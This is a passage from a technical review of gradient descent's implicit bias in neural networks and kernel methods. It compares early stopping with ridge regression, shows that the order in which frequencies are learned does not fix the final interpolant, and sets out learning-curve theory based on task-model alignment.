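The bound is loose in practice. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio never exceeded 1.22 along the path, and it was 1.004 with the best stopping time and the best penalty.

Ali and colleagues also showed that stopped gradient flow minimises a penalised loss exactly. Its penalty differs from one pattern to the next and equals

λ/(exp(λt) − 1).

The penalty from early stopping is close to ridge's 1/t for weak patterns and practically zero for strong ones. In the worked example at t = 15, the penalties on frequencies 1, 3 and 5 are 0.0000003, 0.026 and 0.049, whereas ridge applies 0.067 to all three.

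That difference can matter a lot when the target lies mainly in the strong patterns. Ridge regression needs a lower penalty to fit them accurately, but lowering it also lets in more noise from the weak patterns. Yao and colleagues had already noted this problem, known as saturation in the field of inverse problems. Once r exceeds 1, concentrating the target further no longer reduces ridge's bias, but it still reduces the bias of stopped training.

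Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) turned this into a one-sided theorem in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. If the labels are a linear function of the features plus independent noise, then for every ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's error on new data is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. This settles the case that Ali and colleagues left open, since the target no longer has to be equally likely to point in every direction. The constant can exceed 1.69 and depends on the distribution of the features and the ratio of signal to noise. The proof also assumes that rotating and rescaling the features to remove their correlations makes their components independent, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat restrictive.

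Ridge regression, however, can do much worse than stopped gradient descent. Suppose the eigenvalues, ranked from the largest, fall as i^−a. With n examples, stopped gradient descent has an error of order n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), and no method can guarantee a better rate for problems of this type. Ridge regression matches this rate up to r = 1, but for any larger r its worst-case error is at least of order n^(−2a/(1+2a)). For a = 2 and r = 2, multiplying the data by a thousand cuts the error of stopped training by a factor of about 460 and that of ridge by about 250. The ratio of the two errors grows as a power of n, hence the paper's term "polynomially" better.

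### Why explicit regularisation can still win

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion. They proved that gradient descent without a penalty, stopped at any step, cannot have a lower error than ridge regression with the best penalty, and that its error is strictly higher except in degenerate cases, such as data whose positive eigenvalues are all equal. When they added the best ridge penalty to the loss, the error fell at every step towards that of the best ridge solution, so the only benefit of stopping early was to save time.

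The result rests on an assumption about the target. Stark and Steinberger treat its weights as random, uncorrelated and equal in variance. A weight of size w along pattern i contributes √λᵢ w to the output, so the expected squared coefficient aᵢ² is proportional to λᵢ. Write it as cλᵢ. The best share to keep, a²/(a² + σ²), then becomes

λ/(λ + σ²/c),

which is exactly the ridge filter with penalty σ²/c. Ridge regression can treat every pattern ideally at once. The stopped filter, 1 − exp(−λt), can match the ideal share at only one positive eigenvalue, so with two or more it must lose something.

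Stopping early does only slightly worse than ridge regression in the worked example. With coefficients of 1, 1/3 and 1/5, whose squares are proportional to the eigenvalues, the best ridge error is 0.088 and the best stopped error is 0.090. Under the same assumption about the weights, Ali and colleagues proved that the best stopped error is never more than 1.22 times the best ridge error. Wu and colleagues' theorem ignores constant factors of this size, so the two results do not conflict. If constant factors are counted, ridge regression has the lower error when the target's power is proportional to the eigenvalues, but stopped training does better when the target is much more concentrated in the strong patterns, by a margin that grows with the amount of data. Stark and Steinberger say that their results no longer hold if, for example, the target lies along the leading eigenvector of the data.

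For a target dominated by low frequencies, the choice between stopping early and using an ordinary penalty on the weights depends on how quickly the target's power falls off with frequency. If it falls off much faster than the kernel's eigenvalues, stopping early makes better use of the target's smoothness.

### Stopping after one pass through the data

Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once stops when it runs out of data. Its regularisation comes from the step size and the number of examples. Wu and colleagues compared this method with full gradient descent stopped at the best time and found that either can outperform the other.

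One pass over the data can be too short to learn the weak patterns, so error falls more slowly than with stopped gradient descent when the target has a lot of power in them. For a = 2 and r = 0.1, the worst-case error of one-pass training falls no faster than about n^−0.2, compared with n^−0.29 for stopped gradient descent.

The problem on which full gradient descent fails has one strong pattern, with eigenvalue n^−0.9, and at least n² equally weak patterns that carry no signal. Together the weak patterns act like a ridge penalty of about 1/n, even with noiseless labels and unlimited training. Against an eigenvalue of n^−0.9, this penalty leaves a share of about n^−0.1 of the strong pattern unlearned, so the error is at least of order n^−0.2 at every stopping time. The one-pass method's error is of order (log n)/n, presumably because it uses each example only once and so has little opportunity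 to fit that example's label with the weak patterns. Its advantage may appear only with enormous samples, however, because the share of the strong pattern it leaves unlearned shrinks roughly as exp(−n^0.1/log n), up to constants in the exponent, and n^0.1 is only about 4 at a million examples.

Such cases occur only when the eigenvalues drop abruptly from a few large ones to a great many tiny ones. If the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank with an exponent above 1, as they do for networks on a circle, stopped gradient descent is at most a constant worse than the one-pass method.

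### Classification

The results so far are for the squared loss, under which the weights settle at finite values. Classifiers are usually trained on the logistic loss, which turns the model's score s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and penalises low probabilities for the correct class. When a model can classify every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always reduces this loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, while their direction settles on the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

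*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies early stopping with Gaussian features and labels drawn at random from a true logistic model. Because the labels are noisy, no classifier can be right every time on new data. But when there are at least as many feature dimensions as examples, a linear model can separate the training set perfectly.

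Early stopping is consistent in this setting. As the sample grows, the stopped model's logistic loss on new data approaches the lowest possible value, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. A model trained to convergence has infinite loss, and its probabilities remain wrong by a constant amount, because its weights keep growing. For example, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent, and the loss is about 2.1 if the prediction is wrong. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the score to 20, the probability to 99.9999998 per cent, and the loss for the same mistake to 20.

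These failures concern probabilities, and a badly overconfident model can still choose the right class, so Wu and colleagues also compared misclassification rates. For a broad class of problems, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with stopped training as the permitted excess error shrinks, but exponentially for any classifier that fits every training label. Some models that fit noisy labels exactly do predict well, but in these problems they need far more data. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both the loss and the misclassification rate on new data were low at a suitable stopping time and rose once the model fitted every label.

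The theorem assumes that the stopping time is chosen with knowledge of the true weights, so it shows what ideal tuning can achieve but gives no practical rule for when to stop. The overconfidence comes from the size of the weights and would appear in whatever order the model learned its patterns, so the gain from stopping early is not purely a matter of frequency.

### Beyond linear models

The link between stopping and a weight penalty survives for other losses in a weaker form. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, proved an inequality for any smooth convex loss, that is, any bowl-shaped loss whose slope changes gradually. Let f be the loss and let gradient descent start from zero and take T steps of size η. The weights θ that it reaches satisfy

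f(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(4ηT) ≤ min over z of [f(z) + ‖z‖²/(ηT)].

The total training time ηT therefore acts as an inverse penalty here too. In their logistic-regression paper, Wu and colleagues add that, for such losses, the stopped weights and the corresponding ridge weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. These guarantees cover wide networks in the kernel regime, where the output is linear in the weights, but not networks that learn features, whose loss is not convex in the weights.

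For such networks, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose measuring the penalty instead of deriving it. When training stops early, the gradient of the loss is not yet zero. If the final weights minimise the loss plus some hidden penalty, the gradient of that penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss. The method takes a candidate penalty and adjusts its coefficients to bring the two gradients as close to cancelling as possible. A simple weight penalty has only one unknown coefficient, and every weight in the network gives one equation for it.

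They check the estimated penalty by adding it to the loss, retraining the model without the feature under study, and seeing whether this produces the same weights. The method recovered penalties that they had built into the training. For gradient descent on a linear model, it also recovered the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They then applied it to deep networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and estimated how the strength of the resulting weight penalty varies with the dropout rate and the network's design.

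The method accepts any differentiable penalty, so in principle it could test whether stopping a deep network early amounts to penalising the function's high frequencies or only large weights. But a close match between the gradients does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the original model, and the result depends on which penalties the researcher tries.

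## Does the order of learning decide the final function?

A wide network has learned a share 1 − exp(−λᵢt) of each pattern by time t, and this share approaches 1 for every pattern with a positive eigenvalue. A network that trains long enough therefore reproduces all its labels, including the patterns it learned slowly. If the trained network is smoother than its labels, the extra smoothness must be in its outputs between the training points. For very wide networks trained on the squared loss, theory gives these outputs exactly, and they do not depend on the order of learning.

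### The shortest movement that fits the data

In the kernel regime the output is linear in the weights. If the network starts with an output of zero and its weights move by a total of Δ, its output at x becomes ∇f(x) · Δ. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights by a sum of the training gradients ∇f(x₁) to ∇f(xₙ), weighted by the current errors. The total movement is therefore always a sum of the same kind,

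Δ = Σⱼ αⱼ ∇f(xⱼ),

and training changes only the n numbers αⱼ. Once the network fits every label, these numbers satisfy

Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) αⱼ = yᵢ for every i.

The final function has the form f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ K(x, xⱼ), and fitting the n training points exactly gives n equations in the n unknown coefficients αⱼ. If K has no zero eigenvalue, these equations have exactly one solution. In *Overparameterization and generalization error*, Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020) give the same argument for linear models in general. The weights never leave the span of the training gradients, and that span contains only one exact fit.

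Δ is also the shortest movement that fits the data exactly. Any other movement that does so equals Δ plus a change that leaves every training output the same. That change is at right angles to all the training gradients, and so to Δ, which means that adding it makes the movement longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. The resulting function is the minimum-norm interpolant, which has the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel, of all functions that fit the data exactly. The simplest case is the small linear example of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, in which training from zero ended at the exact fit with the smallest weights.

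The cost takes a simple form in terms of eigenfunctions. As in ridge regression, an amount aᵢ of pattern i requires a movement of aᵢ/√λᵢ. The squared length of the whole movement is

Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ.

For the two-layer ReLU network on a circle, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is 217 times smaller than at frequency 1. A wave of frequency 10 therefore takes 217 times as long to learn and is penalised 217 times as heavily in the final function. Because the same eigenvalue sets both numbers, it is easy to mistake the heavier penalty for a result of the slower learning.

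### What the final function looks like

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) wrote the same result in terms of ordinary frequencies. Their model lets the network's output h change at each frequency ξ according to

dĥ(ξ)/dt = −γ(ξ) r̂(ξ),

where r̂ is the Fourier transform of the errors at the training points and the rate γ falls as frequency rises. In the long run, the output solves a problem in which time does not appear:

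minimise ∫ |ĥ(ξ) − ĥ₀(ξ)|² / γ(ξ) dξ, subject to h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i.

Here h₀ is the output before training. The penalty on each frequency is the reciprocal of the rate at which the model learns it.

For a wide two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, γ is a mixture of 1/|ξ|^(d+3) and 1/|ξ|^(d+1). With one input, these terms correspond to penalties of ξ⁴ and ξ². Taking a derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency, so the ξ² penalty is on the function's squared slope, and the curve that minimises it joins the data points with straight lines (a linear spline). The ξ⁴ penalty is on the squared curvature, and minimising it gives a cubic spline, the smooth curve that a thin flexible strip takes when pinned at the data points.

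The initial weights decide the mixture. *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* analyses a simplified form that leaves out one term due to the movement of the input weights. In that form, the two rates at frequency ξ are r³/(16π⁴ξ⁴) and a²r/(4π²ξ²), averaged over the units, where r is the size of the input weights and a is the size of the output weights. If all units have the same a and r, the rates are equal at r/(2πa) waves per unit of input. The fit behaves like a cubic spline below that frequency and like a linear spline above it, so larger output weights produce a more angular fit.

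A preference for low frequencies can also be too weak to be useful. Xu and colleagues report a threshold for penalties that grow as a power of frequency. If the power is below the number of inputs d, the function that fits the data with the smallest penalty is zero everywhere except at the training points. If the power is above d, the solution is a regular function. The network's powers, d + 1 and d + 3, are just above the threshold.

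Zhang and colleagues also use this minimisation to bound the error on new data. If the labels contain no noise, the target fits all the data, so the penalty being minimised is no larger for the final function than for the target. They derive that, with high probability, the expected squared error is at most proportional to the target's penalty divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. A hundred times as many examples therefore reduce the bound tenfold, but the bound is weak for targets with strong high frequencies because their penalty is large. Given the minimisation problem, the proof does not use the order in which the network learned the frequencies.

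These results describe infinitely wide networks. Jin and Montúfar (2020) proved a version for finite width in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*. It covers a network with one input and a single hidden layer of m ReLU units, trained by full-batch gradient descent on labels from which a suitable straight line has been subtracted. If m is large enough, the trained function is within about m^(−1/2) of a spline. Among functions that fit these labels exactly, the spline is the one whose difference from the initial function has the least total squared curvature, weighted by a penalty that depends on position.

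If the initial weights and biases are drawn from suitable uniform distributions, the penalty is the same everywhere and the spline is an ordinary cubic spline. If they are Gaussian with equal variance, the penalty grows as (1 + x²)², so the same bend is penalised 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0. The learned function therefore tends to bend near the origin, a bias that frequency alone does not describe.

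The final function depends as much on the initial function as on the penalty. Training adds the correction with the smallest penalty that fits the labels, and largely preserves any fast fluctuations the untrained network had between the data points. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the initial function already fits the data but predicts badly, training leaves it unchanged. This helps to explain why large initial weights led to overfitting in Xu and colleagues' experiment. It also means that fitting the low-frequency errors first does not guarantee a smooth final function.

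### Eight points on a circle

A small calculation shows how the cost selects a function without reference to training. Suppose we label eight equally spaced points on a circle, at angles θ = 0, π/4, π/2 and so on, with the values of cos θ. The waves cos 7θ, cos 9θ, cos 15θ, cos 17θ and infinitely many others have the same values at these points. Signal engineers call such waves aliases (in complex notation, they are the frequencies −7, 1, 9 and so on, in steps of eight). The labels require the coefficients of cos θ and its aliases to sum to 1, but don't determine how that sum is divided among them.

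The minimum-norm interpolant divides the coefficient so as to minimise Σ aₖ²/λₖ. Muthukumar and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, solved this problem and found that each alias receives a share in proportion to its eigenvalue:

aₖ = λₖ / (sum of the eigenvalues of all the aliases).

They call the share that stays at the true frequency the survival factor. With λₖ = 1/k² and n points it works out as

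[sin(πk/n) / (πk/n)]².

For frequency 1 and eight points, this share is 95.0 per cent. The other 5 per cent is spread over the aliases, including 1.9 per cent at frequency 7 and 1.2 per cent at frequency 9. For labels from cos 3θ, the share is only 61.5 per cent, and the nearest alias, frequency 5, has 22 per cent. The table compares three kernels, including a flat one in which 800 frequencies have the same eigenvalue.

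| True frequency | Share kept, flat kernel | Share kept, λ = 1/k² | Share kept, λ = 1/k⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 81.1% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 61.5% | 87.8% |

With λ = 1/k², the fit minimises the squared slope, so it is again the linear spline, which joins the eight points with straight lines and keeps the same 95.0 per cent of cos θ. Halfway between the first two points the spline equals 0.85, while cos θ is 0.92. Averaged over the circle, the squared error is 0.3 per cent of the wave's power for frequency 1 and 20 per cent for frequency 3. The share kept at frequency 3 rises to 89 per cent with 16 points and 97 per cent with 32. With the flat kernel, the share is n/d for n points and d frequencies, so it shrinks towards zero as d grows with n fixed. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the signal as bleeding into its aliases.

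*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) describes the regularly spaced model as a caricature. Regular spacing produces the exact aliases, and the division is messier on scattered points. The model is useful because the shares have a closed form.

Including the steps of training in the calculation gives the same result. At each step of gradient descent, the coefficient of wave k changes by λₖ times a sum over the training errors. This sum is the same for all the aliases because they agree at every training point, so the coefficients at frequencies 1, 7 and 9 grow together in the fixed ratio 1 : 1/49 : 1/81. The order of learning applies only to patterns that differ at the eight training points, which are the frequencies from 0 to 4. The smoothness of the final function depends on how the kernel divides each of these patterns among its aliases, and that division stays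 the same throughout training.

### Changing the order without changing the result

If the order of learning produced the final function, a network that learned its patterns in a different order should end somewhere else. Geifmann, Barzilai and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks*, studied a training method that changes the order. Before each step, it multiplies the list of current errors by a fixed n × n table S, all of whose eigenvalues are positive. In a very wide network the errors then evolve as

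dr/dt = −K S r,

so the speeds of learning depend on the product KS, and a suitable S can set them almost at will.

With S = K⁻¹, the network learns all the patterns equally fast. Geifman and colleagues tested this on a circle by training a fully connected network to fit sin(kθ) at different frequencies k. With ordinary training, the number of iterations grew roughly as the square of the frequency and soon reached the limit they had set. With the modified method, the number was nearly constant.

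They then proved that the final function does not change. Suppose that the training loss uses the modified errors and also includes a small ridge penalty of strength μ. The solution still has the form Δ = Σⱼ αⱼ ∇f(xⱼ), with

α = (K + μS⁻¹)⁻¹ y.

As μ shrinks to zero, S drops out and α approaches K⁻¹y, the solution for ordinary gradient descent. S changes how much each training gradient contributes to a step, but every step is still a weighted sum of the same n gradients, and only one such sum fits the labels. The minimum-norm interpolant is unique for the same reason.

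The theorem holds for any S with positive eigenvalues, including one that reverses the usual order. With S = K⁻², a network would learn each pattern at speed 1/λ instead of λ, so on the circle it would learn frequency 10 about 217 times as fast as frequency 1. On the eight points it would learn cos 3θ before cos θ, but would still keep 61.5 per cent of cos 3θ and 95.0 per cent of cos θ.

The formula for α also shows that the order matters when μ is positive, because the solution then depends on S. The order also matters if a network stops training before it has fitted the labels. In that case, equalising the learning speeds would remove the filtering that makes early stopping useful against high-frequency noise. If the network trains until it fits the labels, the order does not affect the final function.

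The evidence that the two methods reach the same final function comes from the proof, which covers very wide networks. Geifmann and colleagues' experiments measured speed on synthetic data and did not compare the final functions. The proof also assumes that updates stay within the span of the training gradients. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, can leave that span and end at a different function.

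Changing the kernel itself changes the final function. Geifmann and colleagues altered the eigenvalues of a standard kernel, fitted pure noise exactly with each version, and found different errors on new data. In the modified training method, by contrast, KS determines the errors at the training points, while the original K still determines how those errors affect the output everywhere else.

Models that are weighted sums of fixed functions give a second case in which the order of learning does not decide the final function. Wang and Gu trained a weighted sum of 64 Legendre polynomials (a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree) on the sum of two waves, one with half a cycle across the interval and the other with nine and a half. The error in the slow wave stayed below 10 per cent from step 6 onwards, and the error in the fast wave from step 111. When they instead used sines and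 cosines, scaled down at high frequencies, the steps were 8 and 47.

This ordering comes from scaling. In their standard form, Legendre polynomials of higher degree are smaller on average, and smaller ones train more slowly. If the functions are orthogonal and each has unit size, all the coefficients converge at the same rate, as Wang and Gu show for sines and cosines. Rescaling does not change the set of functions the model can represent, and they prove that gradient descent always converges to the best approximation in that set. Their loss covers the whole interval, so there are no unseen inputs and only one best approximation. In such a model, the ordering affects how long training takes but not the final function.

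### Low frequencies first, and still a bad fit

Learning low frequencies first also does not ensure a smooth result. When Xu and colleagues fitted their polynomial of degree 11 to 12 points, gradient descent learned the low frequencies first. But only one such polynomial passes through all 12 points, so every method that fits them exactly ends with the same Runge oscillations, regardless of which frequencies it learns first.

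A defender of the frequency explanation can reply that this polynomial is not overparameterised. Networks can fit the data exactly in many ways, and perhaps the order of learning determines which fit they reach. Xie and colleagues make a related point about sums of sine waves, where penalising high frequencies more heavily makes a difference only when the model has more waves than data points.

The eight-point example can be used to answer the reply, because infinitely many functions fit its points exactly. If frequency 9 is given the eigenvalue 1 and every other frequency k keeps 1/k², the patterns of frequency 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the training points are learned at speeds in the ratio 2.04 : 0.31 : 0.18 : 0.15. Before the change the speeds were 1.05 : 0.31 : 0.18 : 0.15, so low frequencies still come first, and frequency 1 has a larger lead. Tracking the Fourier transform of the errors at the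 training points, as in the three-sine experiment, would show textbook spectral bias.

However, the final function is roughly ½ cos θ + ½ cos 9θ. It fits all eight labels exactly but oscillates rapidly between the points. Halfway between the first two points, it is almost exactly 0, while cos θ is 0.92.

Ordinary ReLU and tanh networks do not have such a kernel, because their eigenvalues fall fairly steadily with frequency. A network that first passes its input through a layer of sine waves can come closer to having one. In an example from Combette and colleagues, the eigenvalues of such a network peaked around a frequency chosen in advance. Whether the final function is smooth depends on the eigenvalues at frequencies too high for the training points to resolve, and these cannot be inferred from the order of learning at the training points.

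### Where the argument stops

In the kernel regime, then, the kernel's spectrum causes both the order of learning and the final preference for low frequencies. A smooth kernel has large eigenvalues at low frequencies, so those frequencies are learned quickly and carry a small penalty in the final fit. Zhang and colleagues' statement that learning low frequencies first "leads to" a low-frequency fit is a sound prediction within their model, where one function γ sets both the learning speed and the penalty. It fails as a causal claim because Geifmann and colleagues' method changes the speeds without changing the penalties.

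This weakens their inference from wide networks to deep learning in general. If the learning order does not produce the fit even where the theory is exact, then seeing that order in a deep network is only indirect evidence about its final function. The order suggests a smooth kernel, and the kernel produces the fit.

The argument also assumes that training finishes. Geifmann and colleagues cite a result that for tanh networks with d inputs the eigenvalues fall roughly as k^(−d+1/2) exp(−√k). No realistic training run would last long enough to learn the patterns with very small eigenvalues, so for those patterns the order of learning does affect the result.

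Feature learning is the larger gap in the proof that the order is irrelevant. When the weights move far enough to change the kernel, the gradients ∇f(xⱼ) at step 1,000 differ from those at step 1. The total weight change is then a sum of gradients from many different steps, and there is no fixed span with only one exact fit in it. Changing the order of learning could change which features the network develops, and therefore the final function, but no general proof shows that it does.

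The preferred functions can also be of a different kind. Jin and Montúfar cite work by Savarese and colleagues on infinitely wide ReLU networks with one input. When the units of such a network can be chosen freely and the squared size of its weights is penalised, the penalty on a function is the integral of its absolute curvature rather than its squared curvature. If a bend changes the slope by 1 over a distance δ, its absolute curvature adds up to 1 however sharp the bend is, whereas its squared curvature adds up to 1/δ, which grows without limit as the bend sharpens. A network with the first kind of penalty can therefore keep a few sharp corners that a network in the kernel regime would smooth out. Sharp corners contain high frequencies, so "a preference for low frequencies" is at best a rough description of the effect of this penalty.

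Wang and Gu leave models whose functions change during training to future work. Xu and colleagues add that once the kernel evolves, it is hard to even tell which kinds of components converge faster.

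## When does a preference for low frequencies help?

A wide network trained to the end converges to the exact fit with the smallest penalty Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ, whether or not the true function has a small penalty. The preference therefore helps on some targets and hurts on others. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) shows that the outcome depends on task-model alignment, the degree to which the target lies in the patterns with large eigenvalues.

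To measure it, write the target as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, numbered from the largest eigenvalue down, with coefficient aᵢ on pattern i. The share of the target's power in the top ρ patterns is

C(ρ) = (a₁² + … + a_ρ²) / (sum of all aᵢ²).

If two targets share the same inputs and have noiseless labels, and C is higher for one of them at every ρ, the kernel's error on that target is a smaller fraction of the target's total power at every sample size. The top patterns of ordinary networks are smooth, so good alignment usually means that low frequencies dominate the target.

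### A fixed budget

The theory behind this result predicts the error on new data from the number of training examples, a relation known as a learning curve. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derives the error separately for each pattern in two ways, by tracking the effect of adding a single example and by using a method from statistical physics. Both give the same formula. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler derivation and a more readable version of the formula.

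The central quantity for Simon and colleagues is a pattern's learnability, which is how much of the pattern appears in the learned function when the target is the pattern itself, scaled to unit size. It is averaged over random training sets of n examples and runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (all of it). They prove that if the learner fits every label exactly, the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to n, whatever the kernel. With a ridge penalty they add up to less.

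The eight points on a circle from the previous section give a check. A wave's learnability is the share of it that stays at its true frequency. With the flat kernel, each of 800 frequencies had a learnability of 1 per cent, so the total was 8, the same as the number of points.

Raising one pattern's eigenvalue raises its learnability and can only lower that of the others, so no kernel can do well on every target. If a kernel favours low frequencies, most of its n units of learnability go to smooth patterns, which leaves little for the rest.

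The theorem fixes only the total. To find how it divides, Simon and colleagues treat the values of the eigenfunctions at random inputs as independent Gaussian numbers, an approximation that they justify by experiment. Learning without a penalty then gives

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), with κ chosen so that Σᵢ Lᵢ = n.

This is the same ridge filter, with κ as the penalty. Averaged over training sets, even a learner with no penalty shrinks each pattern as if it had one, because a limited sample cannot completely separate the patterns. As n grows, κ falls, and the learner learns most of a pattern once κ is well below that pattern's eigenvalue.

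Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore take fewer examples and less training time to learn. Bordelon and colleagues describe the effect of examples as a separate spectral principle, in which the learner fits patterns with smaller and smaller eigenvalues as the training set grows. This principle does not involve training time, and the formula holds for a kernel method that solves for the final function in one step.

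The expected squared error on new data is

E = E₀ · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² aᵢ² + σ²), with E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, which the formula also counts in the test labels. The bracket contains the part of the target that the learner misses on average, plus the noise. The factor E₀ is always above 1 and accounts for the way the learned function varies from one training set to another.

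### Three waves, two examples

The three waves from earlier have frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and eigenvalues 1, 1/9 and 1/25. With two training examples and no noise, the learnabilities add up to 2 when κ is about 0.059. With one example, κ is about 0.42. The table gives the predicted error when the target is a single wave of unit size. A learner that always answers zero would have an error of 1.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Learnability, n = 1 | Error, n = 1 | Learnability, n = 2 | Error, n = 2 |
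|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.21 | 1.38 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1/25 | 0.09 | 1.84 | 0.40 | 1.37 |

With two examples, the learner recovers a wave of frequency 1 almost perfectly, but for frequency 5 it predicts worse than if it had ignored the data. The kernel favours low frequencies, so the learner fits the two labels largely with slow waves, which give wrong answers everywhere else.

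Simon and colleagues show that this happens with any kernel when the eigenvalue is small enough. Without a ridge penalty, the first few examples make the prediction of pattern i worse if

λᵢ < Σⱼ λⱼ² / (2 Σⱼ λⱼ).

In this example the threshold is 0.44, so both faster waves fall below it.

The slow and fast targets in the early-stopping example, with coefficients (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), have the same total power of 1.25. The slow target has 80 per cent of its power in the top pattern, and the fast target has none there. With two noiseless examples, the formula predicts an error of 0.13 for the slow target and 1.48 for the fast one. Reversing the order of the eigenvalues would swap the two errors.

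These figures are rough because the formula is an approximation that becomes more accurate with many patterns. Its derivation assumes that removing one pattern hardly changes κ, but here removing any of the three would leave two patterns for two examples, and κ would drop to zero. The formula of Canatar and colleagues formally describes the limit of infinitely many examples, although they found it accurate on average for as few as a handful of examples.

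### Training time and sample size together

A ridge penalty μ takes part of the budget, and the condition on κ becomes

n = Σᵢ Lᵢ + μ/κ.

Simon and colleagues use this to compare the effects of more data and longer training. Since stopping training early resembles ridge regression, they treat τ = n/μ as an effective training time. Without a penalty, κ has the value κ₀. When the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, κ is close to 1/τ if τ is much shorter than 1/κ₀, and close to κ₀ if τ is much longer.

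Early in training, which patterns the learner has picked up depends on the training time and hardly at all on the number of examples, while later the reverse is true. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen this behaviour in deep networks and named it the deep bootstrap. When Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, the error curves for different sample sizes overlapped at first and then separated. Kernel regression on handwritten digits gave curves of the same shape, which separated at about τ = 1/κ₀, as predicted.

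### How well the theory predicts errors on images

Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the kernel of a wide two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, and the predicted learning curves matched the measured ones closely. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs of digits, but C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 had similar eigenvalues but very different C(ρ), and the theory again predicted both learning curves. In these comparisons, the preference for smooth patterns is about equally strong in both tasks, and alignment explains why one is easier than the other.

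The predictions also hold for trained networks of moderate size. Simon and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 ReLU units on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the results agreed well with the predictions. The theory still worked when they repeated one experiment at widths down to 20.

Such predictions are limited as an explanation because computing them requires the eigenfunctions of the kernel on the data and the coefficients aᵢ of the true target, which means already knowing the answers on a large sample. Simon and colleagues borrow the name "omniscient risk estimate" for the formula. It shows why a kernel does well on a task, but we cannot use it to predict in advance that natural tasks will suit smooth kernels.

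Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed part of this burden. They replace the numerical eigenfunctions with a formula that needs only the covariance of the inputs, that is, the variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on of the data along their principal components. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials (a standard family, orthogonal for Gaussian data) in those components. A pattern of degree αᵢ in component i and total degree k has the eigenvalue

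λ = c_k · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …,

where c_k depends on the kernel and on the typical size of the inputs.

The formula implies that, on real images, the order in which a kernel learns functions depends on the variance of the input components as well as on the functions' degree. Suppose that c₁ = c₂ = 1, that the strongest component has variance 0.1 and that a weak one has variance 0.001. A quadratic pattern in the strong component then has eigenvalue 0.01, ten times that of a straight-line pattern in the weak one, so the kernel learns the quadratic pattern first. On uniformly spread data, by contrast, degree alone determines the order. Bordelon and colleagues showed that, for large d, a kernel trained on about d^l examples from a sphere in d dimensions learns the patterns of degree below l, part of those of degree l, and none of higher degree.

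Karkada and colleagues used this formula and a polynomial decomposition of the target to predict learning curves on ImageNet, CIFAR-5m (a large set of images resembling CIFAR-10) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They did this without building a kernel matrix, although they used the true labels to find the target's coefficients. They proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limits, and they report three conditions under which it fails or loses accuracy on real data. It fails when the kernel is too narrow for the data, so that c_k does not fall fast enough with degree. For some kernels, including that of wide ReLU networks, it is less accurate when the data vary in only a few directions. It also loses accuracy as the data become less Gaussian, so it is more accurate on CIFAR images than on MNIST digits or tabular data.

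### Parity, where the preference fails

The parity function, the product of d inputs that are each +1 or −1, is not smooth. Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 500 and 100 units, about 55,700 parameters, on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs for d = 10. The network fitted the training examples but generalised badly. The Fourier transform of its output over all 1,024 inputs differed from that of the true function at almost every frequency.

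The 200 examples were more than enough to identify the parity function for someone who knew that the label was the product of some subset of the ten inputs. There are 1,024 such subsets, and a couple of dozen random examples would almost always be enough to find the right one by elementary algebra. The network lacked a bias towards the parity function over the other functions that fit the examples.

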